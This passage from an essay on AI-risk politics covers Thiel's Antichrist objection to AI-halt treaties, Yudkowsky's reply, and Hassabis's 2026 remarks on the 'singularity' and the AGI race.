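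Thiel and Sam Wolfe set out the political argument behind the theology in the Catholic journal *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that they expect the Antichrist to be a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety and uses the fear of catastrophe to gain power over the whole world. In their view, campaigners against AI risk would unintentionally help this figure by creating the treaties and agencies that a world ruler would need.

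Yudkowsky replied in a statement, quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), that as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. His answer on politics is in an article for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. There he called for a treaty to restrain all the companies at once, arguing that present technology gives nobody enough control over how a clever AI turns out.

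A treaty on one technology is much narrower than a ban on all science, and the treaties on nuclear weapons have not led to a world government. But Thiel's worry has some substance, because governments could misuse the powers needed to enforce a global halt. Enforcement would require inspectors who could find large computing centres in any country, and sanctions or force against states that refused. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone without a halt, which Thiel does not address in his argument.

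Lichtenberg and Gizmodo point out that the Antichrist Thiel describes would threaten his business interests, since Palantir, the data company he co-founded, benefits from light regulation. A motive does not make an argument wrong, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. His better objection is that the theology prevents debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation's details in good faith with people they regard as servants of the Antichrist.

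### The word returns

While MIRI wrote about superintelligence, the heads of AI laboratories began using "singularity", the word MIRI had sold. Sam Altman of OpenAI titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". On 19 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had spoken at the 2010 Summit, closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". The wording was deliberate, and "we debated it back and forth," he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*.

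Hassabis explained his use of the word "singularity" later that week at Stanford, where the first Summit had been held twenty years earlier. According to the transcript published by McDowell (2026), he meant the new era that would begin around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030. He compared this era to ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. This broad sense of the word requires neither Kurzweil's curve nor Good's self-improving machine. He used it as a warning as well as a promise, because he thought society did not have long to prepare.

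Hassabis also told the students that he would have preferred to build AGI slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it had arrived ten years later. He described the actual situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that takes more time over safety gives an advantage to one that doesn't. MIRI's remedy is a treaty to halt the race to build AGI, whereas Hassabis asked for regulation light enough to keep up with it.
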